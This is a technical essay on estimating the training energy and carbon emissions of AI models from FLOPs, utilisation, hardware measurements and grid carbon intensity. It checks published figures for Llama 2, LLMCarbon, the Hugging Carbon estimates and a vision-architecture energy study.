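Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that training achieves. For language models, it equals the tokens processed per second times the FLOPs per token, divided by the peak FLOP/s.

The peak throughput must match the number format used in training. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) lists Nvidia's figures for the A100 as 312 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and 156 TFLOP/s with TF32, a more precise format. Confusing the two formats therefore changes an estimate by a factor of two. Wang and colleagues give 312 as the TF32 figure in their main text, although their appendix gives the correct format.

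The utilisation percentage in nvidia-smi is also the wrong number to use here, because it measures the share of time in which the GPU is running any program, however slowly. With a batch size of one, the Nvidia cards that Enskat and Wiesner tested showed 40% to 55% utilisation while achieving less than 1% of their peak speed.

Llama 2 7B makes a good test, because Meta published the figures needed to check the result. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they trained this model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using A100s. The rule gives

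6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs

An A100 sustains about 125 TFLOP/s at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The run then takes 673 million GPU-seconds, or about 187,000 GPU-hours. At their rated power of 400 watts each, the GPUs use about 75 MWh.

Meta reported 184,320 GPU-hours, within 2% of the estimate. But the choice of 40% utilization was lucky, and applying it to all four sizes of Llama 2 gives a better idea of the likely error.

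| Model | FLOPs | GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | GPU-hours reported | Utilisation implied by the reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 187,000 | 184,320 | 40.6% |
| 13B | 1.56 × 10^23 | 347,000 | 368,640 | 37.7% |
| 34B | 4.08 × 10^23 | 908,000 | 1,038,336 | 35.0% |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1,870,000 | 1,720,320 | 43.5% |

Within one model family, trained by one company on one type of chip, the estimates range from 13% too low to 9% too high. The spread is much wider across companies and hardware.

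Meta reported 31.22 tonnes of CO2e for the 7B model, which implies about 0.42 kg per kWh for 184,320 GPU hours at 400 watts. At the same carbon intensity, the 75 MWh comes to just under 32 tonnes, so the carbon figures also appear to match. This only checks the number of GPU hours, because both calculations assume that the GPUs drew their full rated power instead of using metered readings.

A100s in a long training run probably draw somewhat less. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports a steady 340 watts per A100 during the 100-day training of a 65-billion-parameter model. At that draw, Llama 2 7B's GPUs would have used about 64 MWh. But Touvron and colleagues leave out cooling, networking and the rest of the servers, although the report on Meta's previous models, *LLaMA* (2023), did multiply by a PUE of 1.1. Scaling the 64 MWh to the whole facility, with the factor of 2.09 that Morrison and colleagues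 used for Olmo 3, gives about 133 MWh and 56 tonnes. The 56 tonnes is a rough estimate, but it's probably closer to the run's operational emissions than 31 tonnes.

### How much utilisation matters

Among the large models that Faiz and colleagues examined, utilisation ranged from 19.7% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 39% for Google's GShard. They attribute GPT-3's low figure partly to spreading the work over 10,000 V100 GPUs. About 1,500 of the same chips, arranged better, could reach 47%.

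Halving the utilisation would double the energy if power stayed constant, but a chip draws less power when it runs more slowly, though not in proportion. Enskat and Wiesner measured power in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. With a batch size of 128, an A100 achieved 28.1% of its peak and drew 307 watts on average. With a batch size of one, it achieved 0.4% and still drew 189 watts, largely because it was waiting for data from memory. If power had fallen in proportion to speed, it would have drawn about 4 watts.

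The table gives energy estimates for Llama 2 7B's GPUs under three assumptions about power. The first energy column assumes a constant 400 watts, and the second uses a straight line through the two A100 measurements. The third assumes that power is proportional to utilisation and reaches 400 watts at peak speed.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Energy at a constant 400 W | Energy along the measured line | Energy if power were proportional |
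|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 374,000 | 150 MWh | 102 MWh | 30 MWh |
| 30% | 249,000 | 100 MWh | 79 MWh | 30 MWh |
| 40% | 187,000 | 75 MWh | 67 MWh | 30 MWh |
| 50% | 150,000 | 60 MWh | 60 MWh | 30 MWh |

The measured line is only illustrative, because it extends beyond the measured 28% and comes from single GPUs, which spend no time exchanging data with others. Still, it suggests that assuming constant rated power exaggerates the energy penalty for low utilisation. Assuming that power is proportional to utilisation removes the penalty and gives 30 MWh at any utilisation.

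Dividing a FLOP count by a chip's peak FLOP/s per watt gives the same 30 MWh. Desislavov and colleagues use this shortcut to estimate the energy used in running trained models, and argue that it is accurate enough to track trends over the years. For a single training run, the result is a lower limit at best. For Llama 2 7B, it is 40% of the rated-power estimate.

Calibration can improve these estimates. Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line between utilisation and power for each GPU, with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, though they tested those lines on the same runs they used to fit them.

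### Predicting a run from its design

LLMCarbon automates the whole calculation for language models. It works out the FLOPs from the number of parameters and tokens, using the factor of six. It then predicts utilisation from the type and number of chips and how the work is divided among them, using curves fitted to published results. Mixture-of-experts models get about 80% of the utilisation of their dense base. The tool then calculates the running time, the energy and, after applying PUE and carbon intensity, the emissions. It can also add emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

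Faiz and colleagues compared LLMCarbon's estimates with published training emissions for five models (T5, GPT-3, GShard, Switch Transformer and XLM). The largest difference was 8.2%. The rated-power calculator by Lacoste and colleagues overestimated emissions for the same models by 69% to 132%.

The 8.2% isn't a fair measure of how well LLMCarbon would predict a new run, because Faiz and colleagues took the achieved speed and average power per chip from the same publications as the emissions, leaving little to predict. For example, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs would take 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs at 24.6 TFLOP/s each. At 330 watts per GPU, a PUE of 1.1 and 0.429 kg per kWh, the run would emit 553 tonnes, and the published value is 552. The FLOPs don't always come from the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens either. For T5, the paper lists 40.5 × 10^21, but the rule gives 33 × 10^21.

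The energy formula printed in the paper also differs from this calculation. It multiplies each chip's peak power by its utilisation, which again assumes that power is proportional to utilisation. For GPT-3, this gives 300 watts × 19.7%, or 59 watts per GPU. The prediction of 554 tonnes can be reproduced only with the published average of 330 watts, which includes each GPU's share of the server's power.

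### Estimating thousands of models at once

Wang and colleagues applied FLOP-based estimates on a much larger scale, to models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. They took the 6,638 repositories with at least 5,000 downloads in August 2025 and removed duplicates, leaving 5,227 models. They estimate that training these models emitted about 60,000 (± 24,000) tonnes of CO2e.

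Most developers publish very little of the data needed for an estimate. Of about 2.1 million repositories on the site, only 2,422 fill in the carbon emissions field and 126 mention energy or emissions in their description, together less than 0.2%. Disclosure is somewhat better among the 5,227 popular models. Emissions figures are available for 338, of which Wang and colleagues judged 292 reliable. Only 955 name the GPU type, 179 give the training time, 54 the region and 15 the electricity used.

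Some of the disclosed figures are clearly wrong. One 7-billion-parameter model's reported emissions are 5,380 tonnes, almost ten times GPT-3's, although its training used about 1% as many FLOPs. Another model's reported 0.04 grams equals the emissions from roughly one second of GPU time.

Because of these gaps, Wang and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers. Tier 1 models disclose enough about hardware, GPU-hours or FLOPs for a fairly direct calculation. For tier 2 models, the FLOPs are known or can be worked out, but the hardware or running time is missing. Tier 3 models give a parameter count at most, and if that is missing too, they are assigned the average for their category. Almost half of the 6,638 repositories fall into tier 3, but Wang and colleagues attribute only 7% of emissions to it, compared with 33% for tier 1 and 60% for tier 2.

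Their main formula is

emissions = FLOPs × (GPU power ÷ GPU speed) × PUE × time factor × carbon intensity

where the time factor allows for restarts, debugging and other delays. For tier 2, they fitted a regression on the logarithms of emissions, FLOPs and carbon intensity, with adjustments for the family of chip. The coefficient on FLOPs, its elasticity, is 0.83. A model with ten times the FLOPs therefore has not quite seven times the emissions. Models trained on Nvidia's H100 family emitted 56% less than those on the A100 family, with FLOPs and carbon intensity held equal. For tier 3, a similar regression on parameters gives an elasticity of 1.45. It is above one presumably because developers train larger models on more data.

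An elasticity below one could plausibly mean that large runs use their hardware more efficiently, but errors in the FLOP counts would also lower the estimate. Some of the emissions figures in the regression are estimates too, and some of those were calculated from FLOPs, so the fit isn't independent evidence that FLOPs determine emissions.

Wang and colleagues checked their method against the 292 models with reliable disclosures. After they dropped the 5% of estimates with the smallest relative errors and the 5% with the largest, 74% of the rest were within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82% within a factor of three. The median error was 32%. The trimming probably raised the 74% only slightly, from about 72%, because it removed some of the best estimates along with the worst. Many disclosed values are themselves estimates, which is a bigger weakness. The method gives 33 tonnes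 for Llama 2 7B, close to Meta's 31, but Meta just multiplied rated power by hours. For Llama 3 70B, the method gives 1,010 tonnes against a disclosed 1,900.

In a second test, they hid information from tier 1 models and estimated the emissions again. With only the FLOPs, carbon intensity and GPU family left, the median error was 57%, and 90% of the estimates had an error of no more than 120%. The main text describes this as a difference of at most about 1.2 times, but an estimate with a 120% error can be 2.2 times the reference value. Most of the 60,000 tonnes comes from tier 2, so the total is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

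### Two problems in the Hugging Carbon figures

Utilisation cancels out of the main formula. Wang and colleagues multiply the GPU's rated power by utilisation to get its power draw, then divide by utilisation to get the running time. This assumes that power draw is proportional to utilisation, as in the last column of the utilisation table, but the A100 measurements contradict this. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives 30 MWh at the GPUs. With Wang and colleagues' PUE of 1.2 and Meta's carbon intensity, that is about 15 tonnes, less than half of the estimate they published.

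The time factor could make up the difference only if it were set well above two, which is a lot for restarts and delays. The published estimates more likely come from a different calculation. The appendix describes one that applies utilisation (35% for an A100) to the running time, leaves the power at 400 watts, and adds electricity for the rest of the server. The appendix version is the better one to reuse.

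The other problem is with emissions per unit of computation, which Wang and colleagues call AI training carbon intensity and propose as a standard measure. They report an average of 0.14 tonnes per EFLOP for foundation and other standalone models, and 0.23 for fine-tuned ones. An EFLOP is normally 10^18 FLOPs. Training Llama 2 7B took 84,000 EFLOPs, which would have emitted almost 12,000 tonnes at the 0.14 rate. Meta's figure of 31 tonnes is about 0.0004 tonnes per EFLOP, several hundred times less.

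Averaging could explain some of the gap, but far from all of it. A simple mean over models gives a tiny fine-tuning run the same weight as a huge run, and small runs emit more per FLOP. But with an elasticity of 0.83, a run with a million times fewer FLOPs would emit only about ten times as much per FLOP. The same regression gives roughly 44 tonnes for Llama 2 7B, which also rules out anything near 12,000.

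The reported averages should not be quoted per 10^18 FLOPs, because that unit is probably too small by a factor of 1,000. Putting an A100's rated power and peak speed into the main formula, with a PUE of 1.2, the world average carbon intensity and no allowance for delays, gives about 0.19 tonnes per 10^21 FLOPs, which is close to the reported averages. With the corrected unit, 0.14 tonnes would put Llama 2 7B at about 12 tonnes, which is too low but the right order of magnitude. Even then, the averages depend heavily on the hardware and regions that Wang and colleagues had to assume for most of the models.

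## Why equal FLOP counts can need unequal energy

The energy used per operation can vary widely on a given chip, so energy estimates based on FLOPs, which assume it is roughly constant, can be far off. In Latif and colleagues' batch-size experiment, two runs with the same number of FLOPs differed fourfold in energy. Two architectures with equal FLOP counts can also differ several-fold, because the count excludes data movement and the power that hardware draws while idle.

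### Arithmetic and memory limits

A GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor. For each layer of a network, it reads the inputs and weights from memory, does the arithmetic and writes the results back. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* splits the time into two parts:

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s

The GPU can fetch data for one part of the layer while it calculates another, so the layer takes roughly as long as the fetching or the calculating, whichever is slower.

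Whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits a layer's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved to or from memory. An 80-gigabyte A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations and move 2.039 trillion bytes a second, so a layer must perform about 153 FLOPs per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. The 40-gigabyte version has slower memory, which raises the threshold to about 200. A layer below the threshold is limited by memory, and its speed as a share of the peak is at most its arithmetic intensity divided by the threshold.

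Dense and depthwise convolutions can need different amounts of energy for the same number of FLOPs. A dense convolution combines all the input channels to produce each output channel. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, which takes far fewer operations, so designers of efficient networks use it heavily.

Each output value of a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution takes 49 multiplications and 49 additions, or 98 FLOPs. If the GPU reads each input value once and writes each output value once, at 2 bytes apiece, it moves 4 bytes per output value. The weights are too few to matter. The arithmetic intensity is 98 ÷ 4 = 24.5 FLOPs per byte, which limits an A100 to 16% of its peak speed.

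A dense 3 × 3 convolution with 96 input and 96 output channels performs 2 × 3 × 3 × 96 × 96 = 165,888 FLOPs at each position in the image. It reads 96 values and writes 96, which at two bytes per value is 384 bytes, or about 430 FLOPs per byte. For a single image of 56 × 56 positions, counting the weights lowers the ratio to about 380, still well above the threshold.

With the same 96 channels, the depthwise layer needs less than 6% of the dense layer's FLOPs, but on an A100 working at these limits, it would still take 35% as long as the dense layer.

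The table adds some other common operations, with intensities from Nvidia's guide. The last column assumes the threshold of 153.

| Operation (16-bit) | FLOPs per byte | Highest possible share of an A100's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 3 × 3 convolution, 96 channels | about 430 | No memory limit |
| Linear layer, 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, batch of 512 | 315 | No memory limit |
| 7 × 7 depthwise convolution | 24.5 | 16% |
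| Layer normalisation | under 10 | under 7% |
| 3 × 3 max pooling | 2.25 | 1.5% |
| The same linear layer, batch of 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| ReLU (replaces negative values with zero) | 0.25 | 0.2% |

Operations like ReLU and normalisation add almost nothing to a FLOP count, but they still have to read and write data. A network with many of them runs more slowly than its FLOP count suggests, and a GPU waiting for data still draws a lot of power, as Enskat and Wiesner found.

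### Other costs that the count leaves out

Batch size changes the arithmetic intensity of the same layer. The linear layer in the table has about four million weights. With a batch of 512, the GPU uses each weight 512 times after reading it, but only once with a batch of one. Very small batches may also give the GPU too little work to occupy all its cores.

Slow data loading also increases energy use without adding FLOPs. If the CPUs cannot read and decode images fast enough, the GPUs sit idle between batches but still draw power. This matters most for small networks, which finish each batch quickly.

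Numerical precision also affects energy use. The number of operations is the same at 16 and 32 bits, but 16-bit values halve the bytes moved, and an A100's peak speed is twice as high at 16 bits as with TF32. These peaks apply only to work that suits the chip's Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices. According to Nvidia's guide, the GPU runs everything else on its slower, ordinary cores.

The biggest hidden factor may be software quality. Each layer runs as a GPU routine, and two routines for the same layer can differ greatly in speed. In *Diagonalwise Refactorization*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained MobileNet, a small image classifier, on a GTX 1080 Ti. With the Caffe framework, depthwise convolutions accounted for 3% of the multiply-adds but 83% of the training time. Caffe processed the channels one at a time, which left most of the GPU unused.

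Their remedy was to place the depthwise weights on the diagonal of a larger matrix filled with zeros, so that the GPU could treat the layer as a dense convolution and use Nvidia's highly tuned library for it. This added arithmetic, mostly multiplications by zero, but training ran 8.4 times faster in Caffe and 5.4 times faster in PyTorch.

Frameworks have improved since 2018, but large speed gaps between implementations remained years later. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) timed a stack of 24 depthwise layers on an RTX 2080 Ti. For 7 × 7 convolutions on 32 × 32 inputs, PyTorch took 54.8 milliseconds and the paper's own routine took 34.6. For 31 × 31 convolutions, the times were 734.8 and 96.7 milliseconds.

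Another approach is to fuse neighbouring layers so that intermediate results never go back to main memory. *Fusing Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions for Efficient Inference on GPUs* (Qararyah, Azhar and colleagues, 2024) reports fused pairs of layers that run twice as fast on average as the best routine in Nvidia's library, with up to 83% fewer memory accesses. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reports speedups of 3.0 to 14.2 times over PyTorch's compiler for two kinds of fused block. Both results are for running trained networks, so the gains in training may differ.

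### Seven architectures on the same GPUs

In *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026), Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo tested how well FLOPs predict measured training energy. They trained seven image classifiers on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using ten from each of its 1,000 classes. They trained each model once, for 40 epochs on two Nvidia P100 GPUs, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size (64 images per GPU), and recorded the GPUs' energy use through NVML.

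The models come from four families. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional networks designed to need few operations. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers, and it uses 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions. ViT, the Vision Transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them like words. ViT-B/32 uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, while ViT-B/16 uses 16 × 16 patches and so has about four times as many to process.

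In the table, GFLOPs are billions of operations for one forward pass on one image. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | GFLOPs | Energy (kWh) | Time (s) | kWh per GFLOP | Average power of both GPUs (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.113 | 0.137 | 3,847 | 1.21 | 128 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.433 | 0.287 | 5,584 | 0.66 | 185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.772 | 0.457 | 7,858 | 0.59 | 209 |
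| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.139 | 0.611 | 10,640 | 0.54 | 207 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.727 | 0.833 | 9,935 | 0.095 | 302 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.911 | 2.579 | 38,304 | 0.29 | 242 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.701 | 3.026 | 32,680 | 0.090 | 333 |

The correlation between GFLOPs and energy was 0.85, which Cortes and colleagues take as evidence that FLOPs are a robust but imperfect predictor. The clearest exception is ConvNeXt-Tiny, which used 3.1 times as much energy as ViT-B/32 with only 2% more FLOPs.

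Energy per GFLOP varies even more. MobileNetV3-Small used about 13 times as much energy per GFLOP as ViT-B/16. Its two GPUs averaged 64 watts each, well below the 300 watts at which Nvidia rates this version of the P100, so they were probably idle for most of the run, perhaps waiting for images. MobileNetV3-Small still used the least energy in total, but ViT-B/16, with 298 times as many FLOPs, used only 22 times as much energy.

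### How a high correlation can mislead

The FLOP counts in this experiment span a 300-fold range. Over such a range, almost any measure of size will separate the tiny models from the huge ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Someone choosing an architecture is more likely to compare models of similar size, where the correlation gives little help.

A straight line fitted to the seven results is

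energy in kWh = 0.50 + 0.082 × GFLOPs

The line predicts about 1.2 kWh for both ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. That is one and a half times what ViT-B/32 used and less than half of what ConvNeXt-Tiny used. For MobileNetV3-Small, it predicts 0.51 kWh, almost four times the measured value. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only seven points. Its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98.

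Ranking all seven models by FLOPs gives the same order as ranking them by GPU energy, but another model could easily break that match. At the two ViTs' energy per FLOP, a transformer with 18 GFLOPs would use about 1.7 kWh, about a third less than ConvNeXt-Tiny, despite having twice the FLOPs.

The order may be wrong for these seven once the rest of the server is included. ConvNeXt-Tiny ran 94 minutes longer than ViT-B/16, but its GPUs used 0.447 kWh less. If the CPUs, memory, fans and other parts drew more than about 286 watts, ConvNeXt-Tiny used more electricity overall, despite using about a quarter of ViT-B/16's FLOPs. That is quite possible, since the unaccounted-for part of Kocher and colleagues' newer server drew about 800 watts.

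### Testing the memory explanation

Cortes and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt-Tiny's high energy use to its 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions, which they say are limited by memory. They argue that the P100 worsens the problem because its memory bandwidth is much lower than an A100's, and that the energy penalty they measured is therefore an upper bound for newer GPUs.

But the threshold depends on the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth, and the P100 has less of both. Nvidia lists 21.2 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 732 gigabytes a second, which gives a threshold of 29 FLOPs per byte. A 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, at 24.5 FLOPs per byte, could reach 85% of the P100's peak, compared with 16% on an A100. The result is the same at 32 bits, where both the intensity and the threshold are half as high. The P100 also has no Tensor Cores, which give dense layers an extra advantage on an A100. The memory penalty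 should therefore be smaller on the P100.

Speed measurements on two other GPUs also count against the memory explanation. *InceptionNeXt* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared ConvNeXt-Tiny with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with almost the same number of operations. DeiT-S trained 2.1 times as fast on an A100 but only 1.6 times as fast on the older 2080 Ti, whose threshold is lower. On the P100s, ViT-B/32 trained 3.9 times as fast as ConvNeXt-Tiny. The comparison is rough because DeiT-S and ViT-B/32 differ in shape, but if memory were the explanation, the gap on the P100s should be smaller.

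Calculating how much data the layers move answers the question more directly. For each image, ConvNeXt-Tiny's 18 depthwise layers read about 2.1 million values and write as many. Assuming 32-bit values and a backward pass that moves twice as much data as the forward pass, training for 40 epochs on 10,000 images would move about 21 terabytes. Two P100s can transfer that in about 14 seconds. Even with a test on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard validation set every epoch, the total would be under 40 seconds.

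ConvNeXt-Tiny took almost eight hours longer than ViT-B/32. Even if a very wasteful routine fetched the image data again for each of the 49 multiplications, the fetching would take only about a quarter of an hour. So the bandwidth needs of the depthwise layers explain very little of the gap.

Poor GPU routines are a more likely cause. Qin and colleagues found that depthwise layers took 83% of the training time on a GTX 1080 Ti, which belongs to the same generation as the P100. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that software matters on an A100 as well. When they shrank ConvNeXt-Tiny's depthwise convolutions from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3, the operation count fell by only about 2%, but training sped up from 575 to 798 images a second. The two sizes read and write the same amount of data, so if bandwidth were the only limit, the speed should hardly have changed.

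Cortes and colleagues do not report how much time each layer took, so the software explanation is also unconfirmed. If it is right, the 3.1-fold gap is specific to one combination of chip and software, and a better routine could shrink it without changing the architecture.

### The accuracy figures

Cortes and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The five convolutional networks scored between 94.8% and 97.15%, with EfficientNet-B0 the highest. ViT-B/32 scored 41.5% and ViT-B/16 29.7%. They recommend EfficientNet on this basis.

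A score of 97% is not believable for a network trained from random weights on ten images per class. EfficientNet-B0 normally reaches only about 93% after training on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. The convolutional networks almost certainly started from pretrained weights, and the pretraining data may have included some of the test images.

The paper does not state the initial weights. It attributes the two ViTs' low scores to their need for large datasets when trained from scratch, which suggests that they started from random weights. If so, the accuracy column compares pretrained models with ones trained from scratch and cannot be used to choose between architectures. The energy figures are more reliable, because 40 epochs take the same arithmetic whatever the initial weights, provided no layers were frozen.

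### Rankings that depend on the measure

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of measure can decide which architecture looks efficient. It compared the accuracy of published image classifiers with their parameter counts, FLOPs and speed on a V100 GPU. EfficientNets were among the best for their parameters and FLOPs, but Swin Transformers did better when accuracy was compared with speed. EfficientNet's designers had used FLOPs as a target, so its good result on that measure is not surprising.

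In Yu and colleagues' measurements on an A100, EfficientNet-B0 trained at 954 images a second, while ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, trained at 969 with ten times as many operations. DeiT-S, with more than eleven times as many operations as EfficientNet-B0, trained at 1,227. These figures measure speed, and EfficientNet-B0 may draw less power while it runs, but it would need to draw less than a tenth of ResNet-50's power for the two networks' energy use to be proportional to their FLOPs.

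Dehghani and colleagues give several reasons for such reversals. A deep, narrow network has to run more steps one after another than a shallow, wide one. They found that a 48-layer ViT looked clearly better than a wider ViT with similar FLOPs when judged by FLOPs, but not by speed. Splitting a large matrix into smaller factors can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still make the computation slower on a GPU, because GPUs handle one large multiplication better than several small ones. Setting most of the weights to zero can cut the theoretical FLOPs by orders of magnitude without a matching gain in speed.

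They measured speed, not energy, so their results are indirect evidence about a training footprint. They recommend reporting FLOPs, parameters and speed together, since no single measure is enough.

### Small networks and the cache

*Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2024) measured energy directly and on a much larger scale. The dataset covers 63,527 training runs of fully connected networks, ranging from 32 parameters to about 34 million. Built-in meters recorded each server's total power draw once a minute. Some servers had two V100 GPUs and others had only CPUs.

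On the GPUs, the energy per training example stayed almost flat until a network had about a million parameters, then rose roughly in proportion to the network's size. The turning point is close to the capacity of the V100's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds 6 megabytes, or about 1.5 million 32-bit weights. Once the weights no longer fit, the GPU has to keep fetching them from main memory.

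Tripp and colleagues then asked which network size needs the least energy to reach a given test error. Larger networks learn more from each example and need fewer epochs, so the smallest network rarely uses the least energy. As network size increased, energy kept falling well past the size that minimised FLOPs. The minimum almost always occurred within a factor of two of the size at which the weights or the data for the backward pass overflowed a cache. They conclude that the number of operations has only a minor effect on these networks' energy use.

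They also fitted a formula that adds up fixed overheads and the energy used for each operation, for each layer and for data at each level of memory. It predicted the energy of the GPU runs with an average error of 2.7%, and of the CPU runs with an error of 20%. The formula's structure is useful, but the printed constants aren't, because their units must be wrong. One is 890 joules per billion operations, tens of thousands of times what a V100 should need.

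Fixed energy use was large in these experiments. A server with two V100s drew 374 watts when idle, and setting up and closing down a GPU run took about 656 seconds and 27 kilojoules. Two CPU servers that differed only in the amount of memory and the type of solid-state drive had a 168-watt difference in power draw. Over an hour, that difference adds up to more energy than Cortes and colleagues' GPUs used to train MobileNetV3-Small.

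Cortes and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that FLOPs are the main determinant of energy use, but it found nearly the opposite. Its findings also don't carry over to large language models, whose weights are far too big for any cache. These models are in the range where energy rises in proportion to size, and the fixed amount of energy needed to start a run is negligible.

### When FLOPs are a fair guide

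FLOPs work best within one family of models, on the same hardware and software. The results of Cortes and colleagues contain three such pairs.

| Smaller and larger model | Ratio of FLOPs | Ratio of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 and B1 | 1.48 | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| MobileNetV3-Small and Large | 3.83 | 2.09 |

For EfficientNet and ViT, FLOPs predict the ratio of energies within about 10%. For MobileNetV3, FLOPs give the right order of energies, but the predicted ratio is far off because the smaller model left the GPUs mostly unused. Dehghani and colleagues' timings of four ViTs with different patch sizes, all on the same processors, show a similar pattern. The FLOPs differed by a factor of 84 and the time per image by a factor of 65.

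Larger models in a family often run more efficiently because a wider layer does more arithmetic with each value it reads. Comparing them by FLOPs therefore tends to overstate how much more energy they use. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the A100, DeiT-B needed 3.8 times as many operations per image as DeiT-S but took only 2.3 times as long.

How well operation counts predict energy also depends on the type of layer. Getzner and colleagues found that they explained 98% of the variation in CPU energy for the linear layers of real networks, but only 31% for the convolutional layers. Large dense transformers consist mostly of linear layers, and developers train them with big batches on well-tuned software. This is probably why a single utilisation figure predicted the GPU-hours of all four Llama 2 models to within 13%.

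FLOP counts are a poor guide to energy use when the models come from different families, especially if one uses depthwise convolutions or sparse weights and the other uses large matrix multiplications. They are also a poor guide when the models are too small to keep the chip busy, or when the precision, batch size, software or hardware differs. In those cases it is better to train each candidate for an epoch or a few hundred steps on the intended machine and measure the energy, which takes little compute compared with a full run.

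## Converting electricity into carbon emissions

A training run's emissions equal the electricity it used, in kilowatt-hours, multiplied by the carbon intensity of that electricity. Choosing the carbon intensity is harder, because several values can be defensible even for a run in a single building, and under a widely used accounting method the value may be zero.

### What a carbon-intensity figure includes

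The IEA's *Real-time CO2 Emissions from Electricity Generation* calculates the carbon intensity of a whole grid by averaging the CO2 values for each fuel, weighted by the fuel's share of generation.

Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from gas and half from wind. Burning the gas emits 0.40 kg of CO2 per kWh and wind burns no fuel, so the grid's intensity from fuel burning alone is 0.20 kg per kWh. A life-cycle figure also counts extracting and transporting the gas, including methane leaks, and building the power stations and turbines. If these additions raised gas to 0.48 and wind to 0.01, the grid's intensity would be 0.245. If the wires also lost 5% of the electricity on the way to the data centre, the figure would rise to 0.258 per kWh delivered, 29% more than the original 0.20.

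The IEA keeps upstream emissions and grid losses in a separate database, so its basic figures leave them out. *Carbon intensity of electricity* (Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of consensus on how to do the full calculation and a continuing debate over whether life-cycle figures are comparable.

A grid's carbon intensity also depends on how electricity trade is counted. Resources' *Improving Public Data on the Carbon Intensity of the US Electric Grid* distinguishes production-based averages, which cover only a region's own power stations, from consumption-based ones, which also count the emissions behind its net imports. A region that closed its coal plants and imported coal power instead would look clean only by the production-based average.

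### Annual and hourly values

A grid's carbon intensity changes through the day as its mix of power stations changes. *Aceso* (2026), a paper on spreading cloud software across regions, plots hourly values for major cloud regions over a week in August 2023. Intensity tended to fall around midday, when solar output peaks, and rise in the evening. Grids with steady nuclear or hydroelectric power varied little. Paris, Stockholm and Montreal were consistently among the cleaner regions.

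With hourly data, the calculation becomes a sum:

emissions = (energy in hour 1 × intensity in hour 1) + (energy in hour 2 × intensity in hour 2) + …

If a grid emits 0.10 kg per kWh at midday and 0.40 kg per kWh in the evening, a run that uses 100 kWh at each time emits 50 kg. Using the average of 0.25 gives the same answer. If the run used all 200 kWh at midday, it would emit only 20 kg, but the average would still give 50 kg. An annual average therefore works reasonably well for a steady run that lasts months, but poorly for one that lasts an afternoon.

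Anthony and colleagues studied electricity in Denmark and Great Britain during one week of May 2020. Training in the cleanest hours could emit as little as a quarter of what it would at peak hours in Denmark, and about half in Great Britain. They also estimated the emissions of one medical-imaging model from live data and from national averages, and concluded that averages can severely overestimate emissions, or underestimate them in other circumstances. However, their averages dated from 2016, so changes in the grids over four years may explain some of the difference.

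Differences between countries can be much larger. With the 2016 averages, training the same model would emit 17.7 grams in Sweden and 1,087.9 grams in Estonia, 61 times as much. A large country may have several grids with very different power stations, so the value for a data centre's own grid is a better choice there than the national figure.

### Average and marginal intensity

All the values so far are averages, which divide the grid's emissions equally among the kilowatt-hours it supplies. Marginal intensity is the extra emissions per extra kilowatt-hour when demand rises slightly, and it can differ greatly from the average.

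If a grid supplies 10,000 MWh in an hour, with 7,000 from nuclear, hydro and wind and 3,000 from gas at 0.40 tonnes per MWh, it emits 1,200 tonnes, an average intensity of 0.12 tonnes per MWh. When a training run starts, the nuclear and wind plants are already producing all they can, so a gas plant burns more fuel to meet the new demand. The marginal intensity is therefore 0.40 tonnes per MWh, more than three times the average.

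Average intensity is the right measure for calculating a run's share of the grid's emissions, because all customers' shares then add up to the grid's total. 10,000 MWh at 0.12 tonnes per MWh gives the 1,200 tonnes that the grid emitted. If every customer used the marginal value, their footprints would add up to 4,000 tonnes. Marginal intensity is for estimating how much emissions would change if the run moved to another place or hour, or never happened.

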